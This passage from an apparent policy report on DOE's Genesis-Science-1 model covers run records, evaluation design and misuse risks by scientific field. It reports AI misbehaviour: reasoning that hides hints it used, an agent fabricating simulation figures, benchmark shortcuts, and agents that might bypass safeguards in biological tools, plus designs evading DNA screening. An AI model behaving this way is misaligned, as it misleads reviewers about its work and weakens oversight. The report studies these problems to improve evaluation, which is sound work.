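Exact repetition is worth the extra effort when a laboratory is investigating a particular failure or a disputed result. For most scientific claims, it would be more useful to repeat the task 20 times with ordinary settings and report how often the model reaches the same conclusion. If the model identifies the time step as the cause in 18 of those runs, the diagnosis does not depend on one lucky run. The diagnosis could still be wrong, and with only 20 runs, the true rate at which the model reaches it could be anywhere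 from about 68 to 99 per cent.

### Keeping one version available

Rerunning a query is a poor test of an earlier result if the supplier has since replaced the model. Argonne's inference service, which runs models on the laboratory's own computers, partly addresses this problem. It offers open-weight models from Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside Argonne's AuroraGPT, and the laboratory contrasts it with commercial models that may change without notice, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. Scientists at eight other DOE laboratories use the service.

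If the service keeps a model for several years, a team at Brookhaven can use the same weights to repeat work done at another laboratory, and neither laboratory has to maintain its own copy. A supercomputing centre can easily store even a trillion-weight model, but keeping it ready for use would occupy expensive processors. Argonne could store older models and load them only on request.

However, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its weights are fixed. Batch sizes keep changing on a shared service, which can affect the output, and engineers may update the serving software without changing the weights. Each run record should therefore include the model's name, a checksum for its weights and the version of the serving software. The service could also offer a slower, repeatable mode for audits.

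### Genesis Agent Skills

In October 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) released Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance and workflows for AI coding tools. A skill is a set of instructions and resources that an agent loads when a task needs them. DOE wrote the collection for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but in an open format that other tools can use, according to the department's *Transformational AI and Data*. Ten laboratories contributed, according to *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*.

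The package covers the evaluation and monitoring of agents, data governance and AI safety, among other subjects. In ExecutiveGov's example, a researcher asks a coding assistant to assess the safety of some code, and the request could activate skills that DOE has validated for that purpose. The skills could help groups without a specialist in testing agents follow good practice. But a model may follow a skill's guidance badly or not at all, so a laboratory still needs software outside the model to enforce permissions and keep the log.

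Skills also affect reproducibility because they change the model's input and therefore its behavior. DOE invites users to contribute improvements, so the package will change over time. A run record should include the prompt and the exact version of every skill the agent loaded.

DOE has also published templates for describing agents, models and datasets. Under the Genesis Mission's guidance, every dataset should have a data card that gives its origin, its creators and how others may use it, even if the data are sensitive or unpublished. If the run record links to this card, a reviewer can check whether the agent had permission to use the data. A separate DOE guide describes the agent card, which covers an agent's tools, side effects, memory, evaluation and human oversight, among other things. Agent cards describe an agent's intended behavior, which a reviewer can compare with the log of what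 it did.

### How records fail

A log of every prompt and command can still miss changes to the working files. If a colleague corrects the flame simulation's fuel mixture by hand while the agent is waiting in the queue, the log won't show why the answer changed. The agent's own scripts can cause the same problem, since one logged command may start a script that alters 100 files. The system can detect both kinds of change by saving checksums of the working files before and after each step.

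The system should save the exact text that the model receives at each call. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so agent programs often replace older parts of a long task with a summary. If the summary omits a warning from the solver, the model may act as if there had been no warning, and a reviewer who finds the warning in the log may think the model ignored it.

A model's stated reasoning can also differ from what influenced it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions along with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. In the flame example, the model might cite the Courant number to explain its repair when it had simply kept the first change that ran, after four others failed. Souza and colleagues include a search that retrieves "the reasoning behind the decision", but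 it returns only the text the model wrote. Reviewers should rely first on the commands and file changes, and treat the explanation as a claim to test. A laboratory that runs an open-weight model can at least save all of its written reasoning, whereas suppliers of closed models often show users only a summary.

Complete logs can be dangerous to share because they include the contents of every file the agent opens, which may contain passwords, personal details or unreleased results. Laboratories will have to review a log before publishing it, even if the final result is harmless. A reasonable approach is to keep the full log under restricted access and publish a copy in which a checksum replaces each sensitive passage. An authorised auditor could then confirm that the two versions match.

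Finally, a complete record may still go unread because it is too long. If an agent makes 500 tool calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the log will contain a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need 50 hours to read it. She could ask another AI model for a summary, but it might miss an important changed line. It is usually better to start with the conclusion and follow the links back to the script, the output and the input files, checking every code change and human approval along the way. A laboratory with hundreds of runs could also pick a few at random for someone to read in full, without telling the teams in advance which ones.

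## Testing whether the model does sound science

A good run record lets a reviewer check one piece of research. Before a laboratory relies on a model routinely, it also needs to know how often the model's work is correct. To find out, it has to test the model on many tasks whose answers experts already know.

The Department of Energy (DOE) has set the standard each Genesis-Science-1 run must meet, from planning the work to documenting it for other researchers, with experts judging the outcome. But DOE hasn't announced how many tasks it will use or what score would be good enough for release.

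### Building a test from laboratory work

Unpublished work makes the best test, because an expert knows the answer and the model is unlikely to have read it. The laboratory in the hydrogen-flame example kept two failed runs out of the training data for this purpose. One of them might have failed because somebody typed a reaction rate 100 times too high into the chemistry file. The crash would have looked like a time-step problem. An expert would have found the error after two days, corrected it and got a flame speed that matched a published experiment.

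The evaluator first sets the point at which the AI agent takes over. She packages the solver, the faulty input files, the crash log and the manual, and sets a limit of 200 node-hours. She removes everything written after the crash, including the expert's diagnosis and the version history that shows the correction. She can then decide what to observe for each part of DOE's test.

| DOE's requirement | What the evaluator sets up | What earns credit |
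|---|---|---|
| Go from plan to report | A crashed run and a fixed computing budget | A finished run, with a flame speed and its uncertainty |
| Revise when the evidence changes | Halving the time step only postpones the crash | The agent drops its first explanation and checks the chemistry |
| Recover from tool failures | The job scheduler kills one healthy job | The agent restarts the job without altering the physics |
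| Leave an inspectable record | The evaluator deletes all outputs and reruns the agent's scripts | The same flame speed appears again |

The correct flame speed should earn few marks by itself, since the agent could look it up in the published experiment.

The evaluator lists these requirements in a rubric and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The total score is the sum of each weight multiplied by the mark earned. The choice of weights can change the total considerably. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark, gave 60 per cent of the weight to accurate data, 30 per cent to correct code, and 5 per cent each to understanding the method and delivering the required files. The best agent scored 21 per cent on data, 43 on code, 78 on understanding the method and 92 on delivering the files, or 34 per cent overall. With equal weights it would have scored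 58.5 per cent.

An agent can also make a fatal error and still earn a high weighted total, so it should have to meet a few requirements to pass. An agent that stops the crash by adding artificial smoothing should fail, however well it explains itself. Software can check units, file formats and whether a number falls within a tolerance, but experts must judge whether the agent's tests ruled out other explanations for the crash.

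The test itself also needs to be checked. For *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) had the expert who designed each task solve it first, then rerun the solution from a clean copy in case it depended on a forgotten file. The team scored successful, partly successful and invalid solutions to see whether the rubric could distinguish them, and two other experts reviewed each task. All this took about ten hours of doctoral-level work per task.

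Keeping a task out of training requires more than leaving out one folder. If one of Arcee's training workbenches comes from the same flame campaign, the model may have learned the solver's quirks or even seen the faulty file. The evaluator should hold out the whole campaign, and preferably some entire programs. The Department of Energy also collects held-out evaluations through the same track as training tasks, which creates an administrative risk. It would be safer for a laboratory to keep the tests and run them itself, so that Arcee never holds the files.

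### Argonne's four kinds of evaluation

*EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing method that Argonne developed for its AuroraGPT project. The method combines multiple-choice questions, which test recall across a field, with open questions that require a written answer or working code. In its "lab-style" experiments, an expert works through a research problem with several models and grades every response. In its "field-style" experiments, software analyzes ordinary conversations between scientists and a model.

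Argonne brought in 140 experts to write and review multiple-choice questions. When several people reviewed the same question, they agreed on whether to accept it only 61 per cent of the time. A laboratory should expect more disagreement when experts judge a whole piece of research, and should report that disagreement.

In one lab-style experiment, models had to work out the design of a fast checkpointing system that researchers had published a few months earlier. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key insight, while the newer o1-preview needed one. Perplexity Pro, which can search the web, did well partly because it found the paper. The first three experiments took about 20 hours of interaction and produced about 250 pages of tests and analysis, so this method takes too much work to use on hundreds of tasks.

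For a field-style experiment in November 2024, Argonne collected 180 conversations between its researchers and o1-preview. Of the researchers, 59 per cent reported a noticeable or significant gain in productivity, but only 21 per cent rated the solutions as notably novel or better. These ratings measure how useful the scientists found the model, not whether its answers were correct. The models are now out of date, but the combination of methods is still a good starting point for testing Genesis-Science-1.

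### Rerunning code and rebuilding an experiment

Agents are now very good at rerunning published research when they have the original code and data. CORE-Bench Hard tests this by giving an agent a paper's code, data and basic instructions, but no ready-made software environment. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected the benchmark and tested 20 combinations of model and agent software on its 39 tasks. The best combination solved every task, and several others solved 38.

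Agents do much worse when they have to rebuild an experiment from the paper. Qiu and colleagues chose 30 physics papers and had each agent write the code from scratch, three times per paper. GPT-5.3-Codex, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had the best mean score, 34 per cent. No agent fully reproduced any paper, which would have required scoring more than 90 per cent on every part of the rubric. The same model in the same software had solved 38 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench, so a high score for rerunning code is poor evidence that a model can rebuild an experiment from a paper.

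Newer models do better, but not well enough to work unsupervised. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published results for ten agents on 93 tasks in fields such as antennas, photonics, chemistry and materials. Each agent received a paper, a task description and the specialist software. GPT-6 Astra had the highest mean score, 59 per cent, but fully reproduced only 13 papers. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 49 per cent and fully reproduced seven. No agent fully reproduced any of 71 papers. The agents were better at building and running simulations than at showing that the results supported the paper's claim.

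The ten agents' average scores varied widely by field, with 84 per cent in computational materials science but 34 per cent on radio-frequency filters. Materials science is one of the first areas planned for Genesis-Science-1, so a good result there may be weak evidence that the model is useful in other fields.

Some tests fall between rerunning code and rebuilding it. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) describes a benchmark that removes functions from published code and has the agent rewrite them. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) contains 39 cases from the social and behavioural sciences in which the agent is not given the new data needed to replicate a claim. These cases are closer to replication as the National Academies define it.

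Test designers also have to separate an agent's mistakes from faults in the original research. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) uses only tasks whose code gave identical results in three manual runs, except for a few with restricted data, which test whether an agent recognises that it can't proceed. This makes scoring fairer but leaves out the fragile programs that laboratories may most want help with.

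Argonne researchers have tested a narrower skill, writing code with PETSc, a library for solving large systems of equations on supercomputers. Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, report that leading models wrote readable, well-organised code but struggled to write correct code for hard problems. The models also broke the library's conventions in code that compiled and ran, and an ordinary pass-or-fail test would miss these violations.

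### Original research

Scientists often have to decide what would count as an answer, which a reproduction benchmark doesn't test because its target is already known. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

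The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except with one bug in the agent software. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable, but the agents had discarded them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In one case, the agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

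This is close to the failure that DOE wants to rule out when it requires a run to change course on new evidence. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses during the project, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers can't establish a general success rate. Even an agent that succeeded 70 per cent of the time would fail on both papers 9 per cent of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers who designed the study are known to be sceptical of rapid AI self-improvement. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, and Kirgis and colleagues released most of the material so others could check their interpretation. Both projects were in machine learning, so the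 result may not carry over to materials or fusion.

DOE's laboratories could run the same kind of trial at modest cost, because they always have finished work awaiting publication. They would need to keep the manuscripts, data and internal discussions away from Arcee until the trial was over.

### Test answers in the training data

A model can score well on a test by remembering the answers. Outsiders can check for this if the training data are open, but publishing the test makes it more likely that the next model will have seen the answers. The sensible combination is therefore open training data and mostly private tests. Wu and colleagues published 12 of their 93 tasks, and Cappello and colleagues planned to keep about 70 per cent of new questions private.

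If Arcee keeps its training data private, a laboratory could still check whether the model had trained on the test tasks by writing new tasks after training ends and comparing its scores on old and new tasks of similar difficulty. If the model scored 80 per cent on the old tasks and 55 per cent on the new ones, contamination would be a likely explanation. The laboratory could also publish a checksum of the hidden test before the evaluation, to show later that it did not change the questions after seeing the results.

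Agents can also find answers during a task instead of working them out. Nadgir and colleagues audited the original CORE-Bench Hard and found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading a result from an existing file. They also found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers and impossible tasks. Some of these errors would have made scores too low. Many of the problems became visible only once agents were good enough to reach them.

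### Leakage and weak baselines

Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training, even if no test question was copied. If a dataset has ten measurements of each alloy at different temperatures, and a researcher splits the measurements at random, nearly every alloy in the test set will also be in the training set. The model can then score well by recognising the alloys but fail on new ones. The researcher should put all the measurements of an alloy on the same side of the split.

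In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University surveyed this problem and found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. When they corrected the errors in a group of studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models were no longer substantially better than a much older statistical method. They later helped write a reporting checklist for research that uses machine learning and helped create CORE-Bench.

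A model's score can also look impressive because it was compared with a weak baseline. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim examined 76 papers that claimed machine learning had beaten standard methods for solving equations related to fluid flow, and found weak baselines in 60 of them. For example, a learned model might make a prediction with 1 per cent error in one second, while a conventional solver takes 100 seconds on a very fine grid. If the solver could reach the same error in two seconds on a coarser grid, the real speed-up would be twofold instead of a hundredfold.

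Some newer benchmarks use stronger baselines. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), for instance, has agents work with specialist scientific models and compares their results with those models' published performance. For Genesis-Science-1, one informative baseline would be the same Trinity model without the laboratories' material, given the same tools and general post-training. If Arcee adds that material late in training, it could build the baseline from the checkpoint just before. This comparison would show the effect of the laboratories' contribution, which a comparison with a rival company's model can't.

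The agent software also needs to be the same, because it can affect the score as much as the model does. GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks in Codex but 51 per cent in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own software. Differences in software also explain some apparent progress over time. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 26.7 per cent on the original tasks in CORE-Agent, while Nadgir and colleagues found that it scored 84.6 per cent on the corrected tasks in Codex. DOE and Arcee should therefore test Genesis-Science-1 in freely available agent software as well as in their own execution system.

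### Graders that reward plausible prose

Developers often use another language model to grade answers because experts are expensive. Cappello and colleagues warn that such graders tend to give higher scores to longer answers, answers presented first and answers they generated themselves. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade all ten agents, including one that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. That agent came fourth by mean score, so there is no obvious sign of bias, but its score could still be slightly too high.

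Polished work can be wrong or even invented. Qiu and colleagues describe an agent that wrote what looked like a complete quantum simulation, then drew its figures from formulas with preset constants. Another agent left out a factor of *i*, the square root of minus one, and its otherwise well-structured code produced no valid numbers. A grader who only read the code could miss both problems. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a cheaper version of PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, that grades code without running it. Grading this way is reasonable for measuring programming progress, but not for deciding whether to trust a scientific result.

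Wu and colleagues deleted each agent's outputs, reran its scripts without internet access and graded only what the rerun produced. A laboratory should do the same, and have two experts grade a random sample without knowing which system did the work. It should also include some attractive but wrong reports, to see whether the graders catch them.

### Error bars and reliability

If Genesis-Science-1 solves 36 of 60 tasks, its score is 60 per cent. The approximate 95 per cent margin of error is:

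margin = 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.12

The true rate for tasks of this kind could plausibly be between about 48 and 72 per cent. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many tasks. At ten hours each, the extra 180 tasks would require 1,800 hours of expert work.

This formula fails when the success rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. It gives a margin of zero for an agent that solves every task, which is clearly too small. Nadgir and colleagues used a better method, the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 91 to 100 per cent for 39 successes out of 39.

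Both methods assume that the tasks are independent. If the 60 tasks came from only six programs, a model that did poorly on one program would probably fail several of its tasks. With ten tasks per program and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the margin would grow to about 24 points. Taking a few tasks from each of many programs is usually better.

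When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should look at the tasks that only one of them solved. Suppose the first model solves 36 tasks and the second 30, with eight solved only by the first and two only by the second. Two equally good models would split those ten tasks at least that unevenly about 11 per cent of the time, so the six-task lead is weak evidence that the first model is better.

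An average score is also a poor guide to whether the model will repeat a result. If the model has an 80 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has only a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding on all five of five attempts, but an over 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that reports the best of five attempts can therefore make an unreliable model look almost perfect.

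It would help if the model reliably flagged its uncertain answers, but current agents do this poorly. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and had them rate their confidence in their answers. The agents succeeded in 93 per cent of runs, but their confidence ratings averaged 32 per cent. No agent's ratings were clearly better than chance at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones, so scientists couldn't use them to decide which results to check.

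### What a laboratory should publish

The Department of Energy promises open tools and benchmarks for testing the robustness, generality, scientific validity and safety of Genesis Mission models. For each evaluation of scientific ability, a laboratory should publish:

- The number of tasks attempted and solved in each field, with error bars, and how many the model solved in every repeated run.
- Checksums for the weights, the agent software and its version, the tools, and the limits on time and computing.
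- The results of every attempt, including crashes, refusals and runs that the evaluators stopped.
- The rubric and its weights, with worked examples, how often the experts agreed, and any role that an AI grader played.
- The baselines, and how much effort went into making each one perform well.
- How the laboratory kept the tasks out of training, what searches it made for copies, and what they found.
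- A few complete tasks with the model's full run records, after a release review.

A laboratory should also release its analysis code. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up scientific programs, lets readers regenerate every figure and table from the released data with one command. The laboratory can do the same by releasing scores under anonymous task numbers and keeping the tasks private. When it retires a task from the hidden test, it can publish the whole task package so that outsiders can check whether the original grading was fair.

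## How the danger differs between scientific fields

A model that does research well can also help someone who wants to cause harm. In some fields such a person mainly lacks skill, which a model may be able to supply, while in others they lack a material that no model can provide. For each field, the table gives a rough assessment of what is scarce, what physical obstacle remains, what a model adds, and how much public evidence exists.

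| Field | What is scarce | Physical obstacle | What a model adds | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, advice | Laboratory skill | Obtaining DNA and doing the laboratory work | Instructions and troubleshooting | One large trial, which found at most a modest effect |
| Biology, design | Good data and design expertise | Making and testing the design | New or altered sequences | Laboratory demonstrations and expert ratings |
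| Chemistry | Production skill and controlled ingredients | Making and handling the substance | Explanations and candidate molecules | Little |
| Nuclear | Weapon-usable material | Large industrial plant | Help with calculations and code | Very little |
| Cyber | Skilled labour | Almost none | Skill and persistence at low cost | Many tests and real incidents |
| Weather and astrophysics | Little that an attacker needs | Rarely relevant | Faster analysis, sometimes wrong | Known errors, few signs of misuse |

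The Department of Energy (DOE) includes biology in its open-models initiative, but the first areas for Genesis-Science-1 centre on code, simulation, experimental analysis, materials and energy. The first release therefore raises questions about cyber misuse more directly than about biology, but a language model of this size learns a lot of biology from general text unless the developer removes it. DOE is also inviting teams to fine-tune versions for particular fields, and gives "lab assistants" as an example.

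### Biology: language models that advise

A language model can explain an existing method, suggest why an experiment failed and answer questions at any hour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international group of experts, AI systems now match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The report also says that major developers released some recent models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. This does not establish that the models would help, and the experts remain very unsure how much AI raises the overall risk. The safeguards include filters on users' questions and the models' answers. A developer can run these filters on its own servers, but someone who downloads a model's weights can leave them out.

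Written tests also can't measure whether a person can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the largest public randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy.

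The team randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody received technical instruction, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

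Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have slightly hindered people or doubled their success, but a threefold improvement is unlikely. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people reached the step with a model than without one.

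The trial had little statistical power because so few people finished. The team planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

Part of the difficulty was in using the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image to one. The models also often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants who had them requested materials sooner than the other group but got the right ones at about the same rate.

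The result could understate what a person could do with a model released in late 2026, because models have improved, people have more experience with them, and the participants did not have today's agents to run specialist software. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer. But the result could also be an overestimate, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, and nobody had to join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial, but the team registered its main measure in advance and funders had no authority over the design.

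Some experts are more worried than the trial alone would justify. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that general-purpose models already make biological weapons easier to develop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, called the misuse of AI and biology "a plausible near-term risk" after an exercise about a fictional pandemic. Such an exercise can show which defences would fail, but it can't measure how much a model helps. Repeating the trial with current agents and more participants would be more informative, though any such study needs careful limits on what the participants learn.

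### Biology: models that design

A biological model works directly on sequences or structures and may need an expert user. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) therefore distinguishes two risks. AI can lower the barrier to entry, so more people can use existing biological methods, and it can raise the ceiling of harm, so experts can do worse harm than before. A model that tutors users mainly lowers the barrier, while a powerful design tool might raise the ceiling even if only a few people can operate it.

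The difference also affects regulation. For chatbots, training compute is a fairly good guide to ability, so some rules apply only to models above a compute threshold. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether the same is true of biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) points out that developers can build many of them with modest computing and public data. A small biological model could therefore deserve more scrutiny than a trillion-weight language model, and DOE could easily overlook such a model if it reviewed only its largest releases.

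Design tools still have large limits. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, partly because the data needed to train one did not exist. Later that year, researchers at Stanford University and Arc Institute used genome models to design complete bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and some worked in the laboratory. They started from a well-studied natural bacteriophage. Their result weakens the National Academies' general conclusion, but it falls far short of designing a new virus that spreads between people.

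If a lack of data is the obstacle, a government laboratory could raise the risk by publishing a biological dataset, even without a model. Its reviewers would therefore need to consider what a model might learn from the whole dataset.

Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find out which existing biological AI tools deserve most attention. They identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 advanced ones in detail, combining ratings of each tool's misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability. They placed 13 of the 57 in the highest category of concern, called Red, and 15 in Amber, which calls for a case-by-case assessment, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

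BISI's commentary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that 61.5 per cent of the tools in the highest-risk category were fully open and that only 3 per cent of 375 surveyed biological tools had any safeguards. The first figure is equivalent to eight of the 13 highest-risk tools. Restricting access would therefore come too late for the current versions of most of the riskiest tools.

The 57 tools were not a random sample, so the index does not show that 23 per cent of all biological tools are dangerous. With only 13 tools in the highest group, reclassifying one would change the open share by several percentage points. The ratings are also expert judgements, and Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders can't check them tool by tool because the index does not name the finalists. Keeping the names private is reasonable,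 since a public ranking would direct attackers to the best tools. RAND plans a continuously updated successor with public summaries and fuller details for trusted governments.

Agents could combine the two kinds of model. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects scientists to send questions to agents that call specialist biological tools, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The Frontier Model Forum reports that agents can already perform initial steps in choosing and operating such tools. It also warns that safeguards inside a tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

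This matters for Genesis-Science-1 even though biology is not among its first areas, because Arcee is training the model to operate scientific software and recover from errors. A user could connect the downloaded model to an open biological tool that Arcee had never tried with it. The model's answers to biology questions would show only part of what the model and tool could do together.

### Screening orders for DNA

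Someone with a harmful biological design still has to turn it into physical material. Researchers usually order custom DNA from synthesis companies, many of which belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members commit to two checks. Software compares the requested sequence with those of regulated pathogens. If it finds a match, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order the sequence, as *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* explains.

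This safeguard is especially useful for open models because a company can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer used, without access to the model's weights or the customer's prompts. However, software that looks for familiar sequences can miss an unfamiliar one with a similar function. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares such a sequence to a paraphrase, which changes a sentence's words but keeps its meaning.

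*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, tested whether screening tools would flag DNA orders for altered versions of proteins of concern. The researchers created these versions with open-source design software, and the tools could not reliably flag them. In one test, up to 100 per cent of the altered versions of a toxin escaped detection, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025).

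The experiment took place entirely on computers, so an undetected sequence was not necessarily a working toxin. The researchers then worked with four DNA synthesis companies on a patch. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* recounts that they kept the problem quiet for ten months while they developed and distributed it. The patch greatly improved detection, particularly of the designs most likely to keep their original function.

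In July 2026, much of the same team tested the patched tools on shorter pieces of the altered sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the four tools detected these pieces robustly without further changes, and that upgrading the other two improved their performance. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design software cannot easily produce a protein that both works and evades the patched tools.

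The repair may not last, because screening by similarity will fail if future software can design working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Companies would then need to predict what a sequence does, and Wittmann and colleagues report that no system for doing this is ready for routine use. Screening therefore needs regular tests and updates.

Another weakness is that many companies still do not screen both orders and customers, partly because of the cost. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe a patchwork of rules. Britain has voluntary guidance. The European Union is considering requiring all sellers to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue, and expects to adopt the requirement in 2027. In the United States, President Trump ordered a stronger federal framework in May 2025, but it was still pending in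 March 2026. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require private companies to screen.

It would make sense for the federal government to finish these rules before it publishes a more capable model for biology. RAND also recommends controls on sensitive data and tools, better detection and stronger public-health preparedness, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Preparedness can also deter attackers, who have less to gain if hospitals can contain an outbreak quickly.

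### Chemistry

General-purpose models can also provide detailed information relevant to chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Much less public evidence exists on how far such information would help someone make a chemical weapon. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, reported that they had set a molecule-design model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of these molecules, so the experiment tested only the design step.

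Producing a chemical weapon is often harder than knowing which substance to make. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and plenty of money, released an impure nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Its difficulties suggest that an attacker with this knowledge may still struggle to produce and use the substance. A chemical also can't reproduce itself as a virus can, so harming more people generally requires more material.

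The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, requires states to declare certain chemicals and facilities and accept inspections of them. Suppliers can also refuse suspicious customers. These controls still work after a model's release, although common industrial chemicals are harder to control than specialised ones.

A model could still weaken the barrier by helping a chemist solve practical problems during production. A good test would avoid dangerous substances and compare the model's help with what the chemist could get from books and colleagues. Genesis-Science-1 needs some of this testing even though Arcee does not list chemistry among the first areas, because materials research and chemistry share many methods.

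### Nuclear work

Obtaining suitable material is a greater obstacle to building nuclear weapons than learning the basics of their design. The young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a credible design but no plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either usually requires large, expensive facilities that are difficult to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects civilian facilities to check that countries have not diverted nuclear material.

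A language model can't replace an enrichment plant, so it would probably add little for a small terrorist group without fissile material. It could be more useful to a government that already has facilities and engineers, which could use it to repair simulation code, organise calculations or search technical papers. Genesis-Science-1 would be good at much of this if it works as intended, because scientists in ordinary energy research need the same help.

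Classification and export controls help keep controlled nuclear information out of the model by limiting what laboratories may contribute before training. They can't prevent a general improvement in engineering ability, which DOE would have to judge against what the likely user, such as a foreign weapons programme, could already do.

Outsiders have little evidence for such a judgement. The people best able to assess a dangerous answer often have security clearances and can't publish the questions. DOE's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. In 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had developed software to identify worrying nuclear conversations. This software is useful for a hosted model, but a person who downloads an open model can run it without the software. The partnership does show that DOE has the right expertise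 in-house.

### Cyber

A cyberattack mainly requires access to a computer and the skill and time to find a weakness, but no rare material and often no physical contact with the target. A model can supply some of the skill and can keep searching for longer than a person would.

The evidence of real harm is stronger for cyberattacks and fraud than for biology. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) examined incident records up to August 2026 and found strong evidence that people use AI for cyberattacks and fraud. Its biological evidence is an expert warning from April 2026. Incident records partly depend on what people notice and report, so they can't give a reliable rate of attacks. A lack of known biological attacks is only limited reassurance, because even one could do enormous damage.

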